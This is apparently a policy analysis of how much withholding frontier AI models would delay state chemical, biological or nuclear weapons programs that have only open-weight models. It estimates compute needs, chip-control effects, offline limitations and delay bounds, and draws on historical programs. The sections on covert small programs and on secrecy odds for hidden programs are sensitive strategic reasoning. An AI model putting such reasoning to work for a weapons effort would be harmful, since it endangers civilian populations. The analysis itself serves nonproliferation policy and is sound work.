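Both models use only a small part of their weights for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a component called the router picks a few of the model's many small networks (the experts) to process each token. Mistral Large 4 uses four of its 128 experts plus one shared expert, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896, so it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 27.

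Using only some of the experts for each token doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different ones. If K3's weights were on a disk that reads 10 GB a second, reading the 52 GB of active parameters would take about five seconds per token, and a 5,000-token answer would take about seven hours.

The model also needs working memory for the text it is handling. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, a page from an online hardware calculator, puts this at 352 KB per token for Mistral's previous large model. At that rate, ten people who each give the model 20,000 tokens of documents would need about 70 GB. The amount varies a lot with a model's design, but a small group is unlikely to run out of memory.

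### Questions, agents and training

If an answer takes 5,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, 50 scientists who each ask 20 questions a day would need 5 million tokens a day. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) reports that Ergo produces about 400 tokens a second on Amazon's cloud service. At that speed, a single stream of text would reach 5 million tokens in about three and a half hours. One or two servers should therefore be enough, even if they are slower than Amazon's.

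Developers' own guidance is consistent with this. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* describes running the 675-billion-parameter model on one server with eight accelerators. Lautier reports that Mistral Large 4 requires four newer accelerators. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is a lot for an amateur but little for a government already paying for laboratories and their staff.

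Agents need much more. Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3 describes a 48-hour run in which the model designed a simple chip, and an analysis of gravitational waves by more than 20 agents at once. A program running 100 agents day and night at 50 tokens a second each would generate 432 million tokens a day, 86 times as many as the scientists' questions require. If each agent held 100,000 tokens in working memory, together they would need 3.5 TB for that alone at ApX's rate, more than twice the size of K3's weights.

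Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for K3 because a larger group of closely connected chips can serve many requests more efficiently. The model can run on far fewer, since its weights still fit. That efficiency matters to a company with many customers or a program with many AI agents, but not much to a few dozen scientists.

Tuning a model takes more memory than running it, because the computer also has to store the latest correction to each weight and a running record of earlier ones. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter in all, compared with half a byte for a 4-bit weight. Tuning all of K3's weights this way would take about 45 TB, or roughly 320 accelerators with 141 GB of memory each. A published example that NVIDIA tested used 32 accelerators to tune a model with only 119 billion parameters. Other methods train only a small set of added weights and need far less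 memory.

Training a large model from scratch is much harder still. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 accelerators, according to Lautier, almost a thousand times as many as it takes to run the model. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) reports that the company used 3,000 for the predecessor.

Generating a token takes about two calculations (FLOP) per active parameter, and training on a token takes about six. The table uses these figures to compare the amounts of arithmetic for K3. It leaves out the text the model reads before answering, which would add to the first two rows.

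| Use | FLOP | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 50 scientists asking questions | 10^18 a day | About 4 to 16 |
| 100 agents working without a break | 9 × 10^19 a day | Dozens or more |
| Tuning all the weights on a billion tokens | 6 × 10^20 in total | Hundreds |
| Training a model like the largest Chinese ones | 2 × 10^25 in total | Thousands |

The last row uses ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute used in the largest Chinese training runs. That much compute would be enough to answer the 50 scientists' questions for about 50,000 years, or to run the 100 agents for about 600 years. A state that downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to do this training itself.

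### What chip controls can stop

Export controls reduce how many advanced chips a country gets, but rarely to zero. Suppose a state wants 4,000 accelerators and controls stop 90% of them. The remaining 400 are too few to train a competitive model in a reasonable time, but enough for everything else in the table. If controls stop 99%, the state has 40. That is still enough to answer questions from several research groups, but the state can run far fewer agents and can't tune all of K3's weights. Controls would have to stop more than 99.5% of the chips to keep a large model from one group of scientists.

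This assumes that the weapons program gets every chip, although the armed forces, security services and companies will want them too. Even Moonshot ran short of computing power, but it was serving the public. A secret program has few users and may have a high priority. The intelligence agency in Mali runs models on its own premises, which suggests that a state doesn't need a large AI industry to do this, though the agency's models may be much smaller than K3.

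A control that works today will also become less effective over time, because a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of that fall comes from better chips and economic forces such as competition, which don't help a state stuck with old hardware, but more efficient models do. If efficiency alone improved threefold in a year, work that needs 64 accelerators now would need about 21 a year later.

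But the newest models tend to be larger than the ones they replace. Mistral's largest model grew from 675 billion parameters to 1.05 trillion in under a year. Chip controls may therefore keep a weapons program from making full use of the best open-weight model, even if the program can easily run last year's.

### How soon does frontier performance fit on one graphics card?

Controls on data-centre chips can do little to contain a level of AI performance once it fits on a gaming graphics card. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. This was still its latest estimate for consumer hardware in late November 2026.

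In July 2025, Alibaba released a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters. In Epoch's data, it scored 53 on a general index of capability, one point above OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. But o1 did better on difficult science questions, by 75% to 71%. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag may be longer in real work than on benchmarks.

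The lag may also have grown since then. In a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, Ahmad Osman predicted that in late 2027 a single card with 32 GB of memory would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as a closed model from December 2025. Osman's forecast, which he calls conservative, therefore implies a lag of about two years behind the frontier. At 4 bits per parameter, 32 GB holds at most 64 billion parameters, so the forecast can come true only if someone builds a model that is much smaller than GLM-5.2 but equally capable.

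Small models are probably weakest on obscure facts, because they have fewer weights to store them in. Experts need less help with those facts than novices do. A state can also afford better hardware than a gaming card, so the large models are the relevant ones for its scientists.

### What compression loses

Quantisation compresses a model by rounding each weight to one of a smaller set of values. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights cuts the number of possible values from 65,536 to 16. This usually makes the model only slightly worse, partly because each block of weights has its own scale and partly because rounding errors tend to cancel out.

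The loss in performance is larger for long texts. *Mistral Large 3*, a guide from vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running models, reports that the 4-bit version performs about as well as the 8-bit one, except on texts above 64,000 tokens. Mistral AI gives a similar warning about its smaller Mistral Small 4. If an old laboratory report takes up 10,000 tokens, a scientist would pass that limit by giving the model seven. Agents may pass it too, since their record of earlier steps grows as they work.

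Moonshot avoided much of this problem by training K3 for 4-bit weights late in its development. A program that runs K3 at 4 bits therefore loses no performance compared with Moonshot's published scores.

Heavier compression is riskier. Lautier mentions versions of Mistral Large 4 compressed to 302–378 GB at about 2 bits per weight and to 233 GB at about 1 bit, but found no public measurement of how much quality they lose. A state with only one small server might have to choose between a heavily compressed large model and a smaller one at higher precision, and would have to test for itself which is better.

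### What a program loses by working offline

The most obvious loss offline is web search. K3 made over 2,800 web searches and page requests for one of Moonshot's demonstrations, a history of the AI chip industry. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, Moonshot reports that K3 scores 43.5% without tools and 56.0% with them, while Claude Fable 5 scores 53.3% and 63.0%. K3 is therefore 7 points behind when both models have tools, and 19.5 points behind when only Fable does.

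The loss is smaller than that comparison suggests, because some tools work offline. A model on an isolated machine can still write and run code and search a local library of papers. A good library might replace most of what a specialist would look up online, but it goes out of date between deliveries. It also can't cover every neighbouring field, where experts are most likely to need help. RAND's tests of how well models choose biological tools allowed web search, so the open-weight models might do worse on them offline.

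The model also becomes outdated. Mistral published Large 3 in December 2025 and marked it as superseded on 31 October 2026, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025). ApX lists October 2024 as the end of the model's knowledge, so by October 2026 a scientist relying on its memory would have missed two years of research. Replacing a downloaded copy means bringing in a drive with about a terabyte of data, and the security checks may take longer than the copying. If a program installs the best open-weight model once a year, and that model is six months behind the frontier when it arrives, the program will be using a model that is 12 months behind on average and 18 months behind just before each replacement.

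Offline users also have to provide the software around the model. Moonshot warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if that software doesn't correctly return the model's earlier reasoning to it, and recommends using a tool known to work with K3. A company with this problem can ask the developer or other users for help. Engineers in a secret program can read public documentation, but they may not be able to describe the problem to outsiders. They may also miss a fault that makes the model slightly worse at everything, unless they repeat published tests as CAISI did.

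These losses reduce the open share. In the invented 60-month program, the open-weight model saves 8 months and the frontier model saves 12. If scarce chips, missing tools and an outdated copy reduce the open-weight model's speed-up from 1.5 to 1.3, it saves only about 5.5 months. The open share then falls from 67% to 46%, and losing the frontier model would delay the program by about 6.5 months instead of 4. These figures assume that the program could have used the frontier model through its developer's servers. If the work is too secret for that, the frontier model would also have to run offline, as o3 does at Los Alamos, and most of the same losses would reduce its value too.

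## Does the answer differ between mature, dormant and nascent programs?

How much a program loses by relying on an open-weight model depends on what it needs the model for. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, quote a Cambridge researcher who argues that AI's usefulness to a weapons program varies with the stage of the work, the actor's existing capabilities and its absorptive capacity, which is an organisation's ability to recognise and apply useful outside knowledge. For example, a team with twenty years' experience and a team of new recruits can use the same answer from a model very differently.

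### Three stages and their history

The stages differ in people, facilities, records and experience.

| | Mature | Dormant | Nascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Experienced teams at work | Former staff retired, dead or in other jobs | Trained scientists new to this work |
| Facilities | In use | Closed, decayed or converted | Planned or borrowed |
| Records | Extensive and current | Old and perhaps incomplete | Almost none |
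| Experience | Of the whole process, including failures | Held by a few people, or lost | From civilian work only |

The Soviet biological program was mature. According to Cross and Carus, it employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades. Biopreparat, its nominally civilian branch, provided laboratories and plants that looked like ordinary industry. Most other programs had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed effective weapons. Even the Soviet program left so little evidence of a doctrine that historians question whether the army ever worked out how to use the weapons on a battlefield.

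The United States ended its offensive biological weapons program in 1969 and kept only defensive research. A scientist who was 30 that year would be 87 now. If the government wanted to restart the program, it would have old documents and modern laboratories, but almost nobody who had done the work.

Iraq began with little experience of biological weapons. It opened an institute to develop them in the 1970s and closed it a few years later after little progress. In the mid-1980s it tried again with a small team led by a microbiologist with a British doctorate, and by the Gulf War of 1991 it had filled some bombs and missile warheads. It did not admit to United Nations inspectors until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Iraq's scientists were trained in science but new to weapons work, so trials of AI models with novices are a poor guide even to a nascent state program.

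Real programs mix the stages. Iraq restarted its biological work at its main chemical weapons site, so the same organisation was experienced in one field and a beginner in the other. A mature program may have lost a skill it once had, and may have no more experience than a beginner with a very recent method. A particular state is therefore better assessed as Zhang proposes, with separate ratings on six attributes, including prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The three labels are still useful for working out what kind of help matters at each stage.

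### What the United States alleges today

The U.S. State Department (2025) defines a state biological warfare program as a "leadership-approved effort" to acquire, develop, produce or keep biological agents as weapons. Its April 2025 report on arms control compliance makes findings about four countries, all of which deny having biological weapons. The last column of the table gives the report's comments on their declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention.

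| Country | US finding | What the country has declared |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive program, which it took over from the Soviet Union and developed further | "Nothing new to declare" on biodefence research, year after year |
| North Korea | Has a national offensive program, with some capability since at least the 1960s | One report, in 1990, with nothing to declare |
| Iran | Has not given up its intention to do offensive research, and keeps civilian work that it could convert | Incomplete reports in 2016 and 2021; earlier reports mention only some defensive studies |
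| China | Had a program from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s; recent military research on toxins raises concerns | A report every year since 1989, none of which mentions an offensive program |

If these findings are right, Russia and North Korea have mature programs. China's program would be dormant if it ended in the 1980s, though the State Department says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated it. Iran fits none of the stages well, because its civilian science is sophisticated but the State Department doesn't know whether Iran's leaders have given any order to keep a weapons option open.

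The biological findings mention AI only in connection with China. The State Department thinks China probably can't make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation, but probably can use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. This suggests that American analysts consider equipment a tighter constraint than software. It doesn't show whether open-weight models matter more than closed ones, because "publicly available" could also cover closed models that anyone may use.

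The State Department covers chemical weapons in a separate report. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the edition covering 2021 found that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had not kept their commitments. In July 2025 the United States told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the chemical treaty, that Russia had clearly violated it by using chemical munitions in Ukraine (United States, 2025). It also said it had determined that Sudan had used chemical weapons, and welcomed Sudan's creation of a committee to investigate. Russia and Sudan deny the charges. China, which says it complies with the treaty, declared a small former program in 1997. More than 500 inspections have verified its dismantlement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. An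 accusation of use reveals little about how advanced a program is, because a state can use old or simple weapons.

All these findings rest largely on secret intelligence, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence. The list of accused states also changes. The edition covering 2002 and 2003 named six countries over biological weapons, including Cuba and Syria (Arms Control Association), but neither appears in the 2025 biological findings. Cross and Carus write that Western intelligence overestimated the German program in the Second World War, largely missed the Japanese one and grossly underestimated the Soviet one. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly on the claim, later found to be false, that Iraq had revived its lapsed program.

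Russia, for its part, alleges that biological laboratories in Ukraine developed weapons components, which Ukraine denies. In September 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, complained that the United States and Ukraine had not answered questions about the alleged laboratories, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* (2026). The United Nations had said in March 2022 that it had no information that either country had breached the treaty.

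### Mature programs and new problems

According to the United States, Russia can already produce and deploy biological weapons for a range of military purposes. Withholding a frontier model would leave that capability in place and could only slow improvements and routine work such as reading papers and analysing data. An open-weight model is probably good enough for the routine work.

This suggests that in a mature program the open share is high for familiar work but low for new problems, where the scientists' expertise can't make up for a model's weaker reasoning.

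However, mature programs may rarely lack ideas. Cross and Carus find that the scientists who promoted such programs in Britain, Japan, South Africa and elsewhere rarely had a deep military rationale, and that some programs looked for a purpose only after they had begun. If a program's leaders don't know what they want a new weapon for, or its ministry won't pay for one, faster research changes little. This is a good reason to doubt that frontier models matter much to mature programs overall, but it doesn't affect open models' share of the scientific work.

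Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving experienced scientists two harmless problems each, one from their daily work and one that is new to them, and randomly assigning which model each scientist uses. If the frontier model's advantage is about the same on both problems, the distinction between routine and new work is wrong. Historians could test the objection by using the old American program's records to estimate how much of each delay came from unsolved science and how much from budgets and indecision.

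### Recovering what a program has lost

A dormant program lacks people who remember how the work was done. The American nuclear weapons complex had this problem in the 2000s, when it needed a material it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who knew it had retired or left. Relearning the process delayed the refurbishment of a warhead, although the complex had money, secure sites and thousands of skilled staff.

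An AI model can help a dormant program search its archive, match reports that use different names for the same thing, and list the people who worked on each part. An open-weight model can do most of this offline. New staff still have to practise until they get reliable results, and neither open-weight nor frontier models shorten that practice much. The total benefit from AI is therefore probably modest, with open-weight models providing most of it.

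This reasoning is weaker if the archive is incomplete. If half the reports are missing, someone has to infer what they contained, and frontier models are strongest at that kind of reasoning. A frontier model might also diagnose failed attempts better, so that staff need fewer attempts. But a model may fill a gap with something plausible and wrong, which a team without veterans would struggle to notice. A state with a strong civilian biotechnology industry might also ignore its archive and start again with modern methods, and its program would then effectively be a nascent one with good scientists.

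A fair test would use a harmless product that a company stopped making decades ago, such as a dye or a photographic film. The organisers would give several teams the same incomplete archive and randomly assign each team ordinary search software, an open-weight model or a frontier model. They would then measure how long each team takes to make a product that meets the original specification. If teams with a frontier model finish well ahead of teams with an open-weight model, recovering lost skill depends more on reasoning than the hypothesis assumes.

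Syria shows how much of a program can survive its official end. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a program that experts thought had been eliminated by 2016, but SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* reports that investigators later proved Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. A new government promised in 2025 to help dismantle what was left. The OPCW's executive council decided in October 2025 to speed up the destruction of any remnants, and in March 2026 the OPCW issued its 150th monthly report on Syria (OPCW 2026). Inspectors who find and secure old documents and equipment make a restart harder, whatever AI models are available. That work is now less certain because the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026).

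### Starting with little experience

A nascent program needs to learn what the work involves, plan it, and hire and train people. Open-weight models can already explain, teach and draft plans. Zhang notes that in OpenAI's 2025 test of written questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed model. The best open-weight and closed models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Although the test measured written answers, those are much of what a beginner wants from a model.

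A nascent program is also the least able to act on good advice. It has few facilities, its staff have never worked together, and it may have to compete with established ministries for money. Iraq's first attempt failed although the government wanted it, and the second did better with a new team at a site that already made chemical weapons. A government has to make such an arrangement itself, even if a frontier model recommends it. So a nascent program may get most of the available help from an open-weight model and still progress slowly.

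A strong objection to this hypothesis is that a beginner may build months of work on a mistake an expert would have noticed. A nascent program might therefore gain more than a mature one from a frontier model's greater reliability. It would also gain the most from a model that could replace scarce specialists, the ability that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes. General microbiologists did well in Anthropic's first rice exercise, which fits this objection, but that result did not recur in the second.

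The formula for the limit on the overall speed-up shows how much this objection matters. All the figures in the table are invented. In the last row, unnoticed mistakes add eight months to the program with the open-weight model and three with the frontier model.

| Program | Months without AI | AI-addressable months | Speed-up, open / frontier | Total months, open / frontier | Open share | Cost of denial |
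|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature, working on a new problem | 36 | 18 | 1.3 / 2 | 31.8 / 27 | 46% | 4.8 months |
| Dormant | 60 | 15 | 1.5 / 1.8 | 55 / 53.3 | 75% | 1.7 months |
| Nascent | 120 | 24 | 2 / 2.4 | 108 / 106 | 86% | 2 months |
| Nascent, with unnoticed mistakes | 120 | 24 | 2 / 2.4 | 116 / 109 | 36% | 7 months |

If model errors are ignored, AI saves the nascent program more months than it saves the mature or dormant program, but the nascent program loses only two months without access to the frontier model. When errors are counted, it loses more from lacking that access than the mature program does. Which stage needs frontier access most therefore depends on how often beginners catch a model's errors and how much less often a frontier model makes them.

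Both can be measured. Researchers could give scientists with doctorates advice on a project in a harmless field that is new to them, plant known errors in some of it, and count how many the scientists catch before starting work. Separately, specialists could count the serious errors in the open-weight and frontier models' advice on the same project. If the open-weight model makes few more errors than the frontier model, or the scientists catch most errors, the results would be consistent with the original hypothesis.

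### Would AI favour a small hidden program?

Small programs were common long before AI. Cross and Carus find that most of those since the Second World War have belonged to intelligence and security services seeking to assassinate opponents, not to armies preparing for war. A recent allegation fits this pattern. In February 2026, European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been assassinated with a toxin, according to the Atlantic Council's *Promote the antidote*. Russia denies killing him.

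A small program is also harder to find. A large one needs military units, exercises and doctrine, all of which leave traces. But research alone looks almost the same as civilian science, according to Cross and Carus. If AI let a few people do the work of many, it could make a small program more attractive than a large one.

Something like this has already happened in hacking. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used AI at every stage of its operations against more than 20 organisations, and says such campaigns would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier. But hackers do nearly all their work on computers. Suppose 30 of the 100 people in a weapons program do desk work, and a frontier model lets 10 of them do the work of all 30. The program still needs 80 people, whereas with the same gain a hacking group of 100 could shrink to about 33.

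To see what the smaller staff is worth in secrecy, let N be the number of people who know the program's purpose and q the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year. If they act independently, then over Y years

chance of staying secret = (1 − q)^(N × Y)

If q, each person's yearly chance of exposing the program, is 0.5%, a program of 100 people has about an 8% chance of staying secret for five years, and one of 80 has about a 13% chance. But if the frontier model that reduces the staff to 80 runs on a company's servers, the company may expose the program too. A 10% chance of that each year lowers the 13% to 8%, which cancels the benefit of the smaller staff. With an open-weight model that leaves 85 people on the staff, the chance of staying secret is about 12%. On these invented figures, the less capable open-weight model is better for a program that values secrecy above speed.

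The calculation overstates the benefit for a program that already hides its purpose from most of its staff, as Biopreparat did, because those people are not part of N. It also treats everyone who knows the purpose as equally dangerous, although a single senior defector can do great damage, as Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, did when he defected to Britain in 1989.

Experts disagree about whether new technology makes states want biological weapons. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* argues that advances in AI and genetics are overcoming many of the difficulties that used to make these weapons impractical. Mauroni and Cross (2025), in *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?*, contend that biotechnology has transformed a threat that most armies still imagine as open spraying over wide areas. Cross and Carus dispute the more alarming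 versions of this argument. They say states have avoided biological weapons mainly because they have little military use, and that technology hasn't changed this. They count only about two dozen programs since 1900, with a peak of ten at one time in the late 1970s, and consider today's number historically low despite enormous progress in biology.

The low count is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to Cross and Carus, intelligence services are largely incapable of detecting small covert programs. If a security service somewhere had already started one because of AI, the count would probably be the same. Such a program might not have its government's approval. During the Second World War the SS pursued offensive biological work against Hitler's explicit orders, and the State Department's definition of a program would exclude such unauthorised efforts.

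AI help with desk work probably makes small efforts a little easier to start and hide, but not much more capable. A program meant for war still needs the plants, equipment and experienced organisation that made large programs visible. The National Defense University, which trains American officers, published an analysis in December 2025 arguing that AI could strengthen checks on compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons, but could also help states evade them. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, expects knowledge to be difficult to restrict and puts more weight on changing what states stand to gain from such weapons.

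Civilian biotechnology companies could provide better evidence about small programs than intelligence services can. If their laboratories get the same results with far fewer people after adopting AI, a hidden weapons program probably could too. If the companies cut only office staff, a small program would remain nearly as limited as it was before AI.

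## What is a lag of months worth against a program that takes years?

A program limited to open-weight models, whatever its size or stage, doesn't keep the same tools for years. In the 60-month example, the open-weight model gave the same speed-up throughout, so losing the frontier model delayed the program by four months. If the program can download an equally good model after six months, the delay is much shorter.

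### From a lag to a delay

Suppose AI can help with part of a program's work, and that part would take unaided scientists A months. A frontier model makes it s_f times as fast, and the best open-weight model makes it s_o times as fast. After g months, a new open-weight model matches that frontier model.

With the frontier model, the work takes A/sf months. Without it, the program gets through so × g months' worth of work in the first g months and does the rest at the frontier model's speed, so the total is

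g + (A − so × g)/sf = A/sf + g × (1 − so/sf)

The difference between the two is the delay:

delay = g × (1 − so/sf)

If the weaker model speeds up work by a factor of 1.5 and the better one by a factor of 2, a lag of six months delays the program by 1.5 months. In its first six months, the program does nine months' worth of work instead of twelve. Once it has the better model, it makes up the missing three months' worth in 1.5 months.

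The formula no longer contains A, so a program with 48 months of addressable work loses no more time than one with 24, as long as the work lasts longer than the lag. If the work ends sooner, the delay is shorter. For example, six months' worth of work takes four months with the open-weight model and three with the frontier one, so the program loses one month.

The table gives the delay in months for other invented speed-ups and for the range of plausible lags.

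| Speed-up, open / frontier | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 / 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1.1 / 2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 / 4 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Work stops without the frontier model | 4 | 6 | 8 |

### Why the delay cannot exceed the lag

A weapons program that relies on open-weight models doesn't lose more time with every new closed model, as long as open-weight models can always do what the frontier could do g months earlier and capability never falls. This is true even though closed developers will have something better by the time an open-weight model matches today's frontier.

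If open-weight models trail the frontier by g months, a program that uses them finishes at most g months later than an otherwise identical program with frontier models. Suppose the program with open-weight models did nothing for g months, then repeated each of the other program's steps g months late. It would have equally good tools at every step and would finish exactly g months later. A real program would use those first months, which could only bring the finish forward. The argument also covers laboratory work, construction and waiting, because the program repeats those steps too.

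The first formula still gives the delay when the frontier keeps improving, if s_o is the speed-up from open-weight models over the first g months of AI-addressable work and s_f is the speed-up from frontier models at the end of that work. Suppose the lag g is six months, s_o is 1.5 and s_f is 4. In its first six months, the program with open-weight models does work that would take nine months without AI. The program with frontier models would need 2.25 months to do the same amount of work at the end. The delay is therefore 6 − 2.25, or 3.75 months, however many new models appear in between.

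### How the assumptions can fail

If developers stop publishing weights, the program has to keep using the last model it downloaded. The delay then depends on how much work is left, as in the original 60-month example, and it grows if the frontier keeps improving. But it can't exceed the time the old model needs for the addressable work, which is 16 months in the example. The delay would reach 16 months only if a frontier model did that work instantly.

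If the lag grows during the program, the limit is the longest time that any level of capability takes to reach the program. For example, if the lag grows from six months to twelve, the limit rises to twelve months. A program that updates an isolated machine only once a year also has a longer lag than the public record suggests.

A state can shorten the lag if it has other routes to frontier capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, distinguishes the time until an open-weight model appears from the time until a particular actor can use an adequate substitute from any source. He assumes that each route has a constant chance of succeeding in any month, so the rates add. If an adequate open-weight model would take six months on average to arrive and access through a reseller would take twelve, the state would have one or the other after four months on average. A state that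 already has an adequate substitute loses no time.

People who expect a long delay often point to a decisive ability that appears first at the frontier. If the program can make no progress without that ability, the delay equals the full lag, as in the last row of the table. The delay is longer than that only if open-weight models take unusually long to acquire this particular ability. That could happen, since an average over many tests can hide a longer lag on some of them. AISI, for example, found a longer lag on long cyber tasks.

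The bound also assumes that every step can shift by the same number of months, but the dates of budgets, elections and wars do not shift with the program's schedule. If a ministry reviews projects once a year, a team that misses the review by two weeks may be delayed by a year.

### How long past programs took

The best records of how long weapons programs take come from nuclear programs. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans examines 17 dedicated nuclear projects begun between 1942 and 2001. He measures duration from the leadership's decision to seek a bomb to the first successful test or the first operational weapons. The table compares the durations of some of the successful projects with the 1.5-month delay from the example and the upper limit for a six-month lag.

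| Project | Years to success | 1.5 months as a share | 6 months as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, from 1942 | 3 | 4% | 17% |
| Soviet Union, from 1945 | 4 | 3% | 13% |
| China, from 1955 | 9 | 1% | 6% |
| Pakistan, from 1972 | 18 | 0.7% | 3% |
| North Korea, from 1980 | 29 | 0.4% | 2% |

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College quoted by Mahoning Matters, says the states that succeeded took about ten years on average. Hymans warns that all such lists are unreliable, because states hide their projects and scholars disagree about when a project began.

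The projects became slower as the science became better known. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, and those three took about 17 years on average. The ten-year difference between the averages is 80 times the 1.5-month delay. Hymans attributes much of the slowdown to management. The successful early projects let scientists control their own work, while many later ones belonged to governments whose leaders interfered in technical decisions. An AI model cannot stop leaders from overruling their engineers.

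There are fewer comparable figures for biological and chemical programs. Iraq's second biological program took roughly five or six years to produce filled weapons, so a delay of 1.5 months is about 2% of that time. Chemical weapons can take far less time when a state's industry already makes what it needs. Germany carried out its first large chlorine attack in April 1915, less than nine months after the First World War began. A delay of a few months would seriously set back a project that short, but AI would probably contribute little to such a project.

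Nuclear programs may therefore be too slow to show how much a lag of months matters. They also depend on a scarce material, enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that this physical bottleneck made efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons at least partly enforceable. A biological program has no obvious equivalent, so research may take up more of its time, and help with research may matter more.

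Experts disagree so much about how quickly a state could succeed that nobody could detect a delay of a few weeks. Hymans quotes two veterans of the American nuclear program who thought any well-industrialised country could have a bomb in less than three years. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, a Stanford project description, asks whether disarmed states could rearm in five days, five weeks, five months or five years, and attributes the lack of clear predictions to analytic failures.

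### Export controls and sabotage

Governments have used other means to slow weapons programs, with results that are hard to measure. In a later essay, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans considers whether export bans and inspections explain why recent nuclear projects took so long. He thinks they can't be the main cause, because they were weak until about the time of the 1991 Gulf War and the slowdown began well before that. Inspectors and Western intelligence services did not know about Iraq's large nuclear project until the end of that war.

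Sabotage can backfire. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, which Hymans says was not a real proliferation threat. The attack angered Iraq's nuclear scientists, who responded enthusiastically when Saddam Hussein ordered them to build a bomb in secret. Over nearly a decade, the project spent roughly a billion dollars and produced no highly enriched uranium. Hymans blames mismanagement and unreliable foreign suppliers. The lack of good suppliers probably did slow the project, though mismanagement may have slowed it more.

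Losing access to a frontier model is unlikely to provoke a state the way an air raid does. It would also probably set a weapons program back less than losing an essential machine or material, because the program could switch to an open-weight model immediately and to a better one within months.

### When a short delay matters

A few months can matter even in a program that takes years, if an important event falls within them. The Manhattan Project produced its first bombs just before the end of the Second World War. If it had taken six months longer, the bombs would have arrived after the invasion of Japan was due to start in November 1945.

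China's case is less clear. Its first test came in 1964, three years ahead of schedule, and Hymans doubts that the project would have survived the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, if it had still been unfinished. A two-year delay might therefore have stopped it for a decade or more, while a six-month delay would still have let the scientists test a bomb more than a year before the Cultural Revolution began.

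Nobody can know in advance whether a crisis will begin during the delay, but the odds are easy to estimate. Suppose that crises in which a state might use or threaten to use its new weapon come at random, about once every ten years. The chance that one begins during a delay of 1.5 months is about 1%, and during a delay of six months it is about 5%. Those chances are small, but the harm the delay might prevent is very large.

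A crisis doesn't necessarily make faster work possible. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash program to make a single bomb within months from enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied years before. It made almost no progress because of technical problems. Better technical advice might have helped with some of them, so a frontier model could matter more in a crash program than in a normal one. A crash program is also likely to end before open-weight models catch up.

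A similar calculation applies to races. If either of two rival programs could finish first by up to three years, and every gap within that range is equally likely, delaying one of them by 1.5 months changes the winner about 2% of the time, and delaying it by six months does so about 8% of the time. The chance of changing the winner is higher if intelligence services know that the race is close, though they have seldom known that much about secret programs.

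A longer program also has more chances to fail. Six of the 17 nuclear projects in Hymans's data ended without a bomb, which is about one failure for every 35 years of work across all the projects. At that rate, an extra 1.5 months adds about 0.4 percentage points to the chance that a project fails, and an extra six months adds about 1.4 points. The delay also gives inspectors more time to find the program and its staff more time to defect.

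The bound on the delay already covers every model withheld, so withholding ten successive frontier models doesn't delay a program ten times. Delays add up only if they have different causes, such as a lost supplier or a cut in funding, and affect tasks that other work is waiting for. However, withholding one model can delay several countries' programs at once, so the total benefit may be greater than the effect on any one of them.

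### The lag as a buffer for adaptation

Defenders can use the lag even if it barely slows the program. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the interval between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

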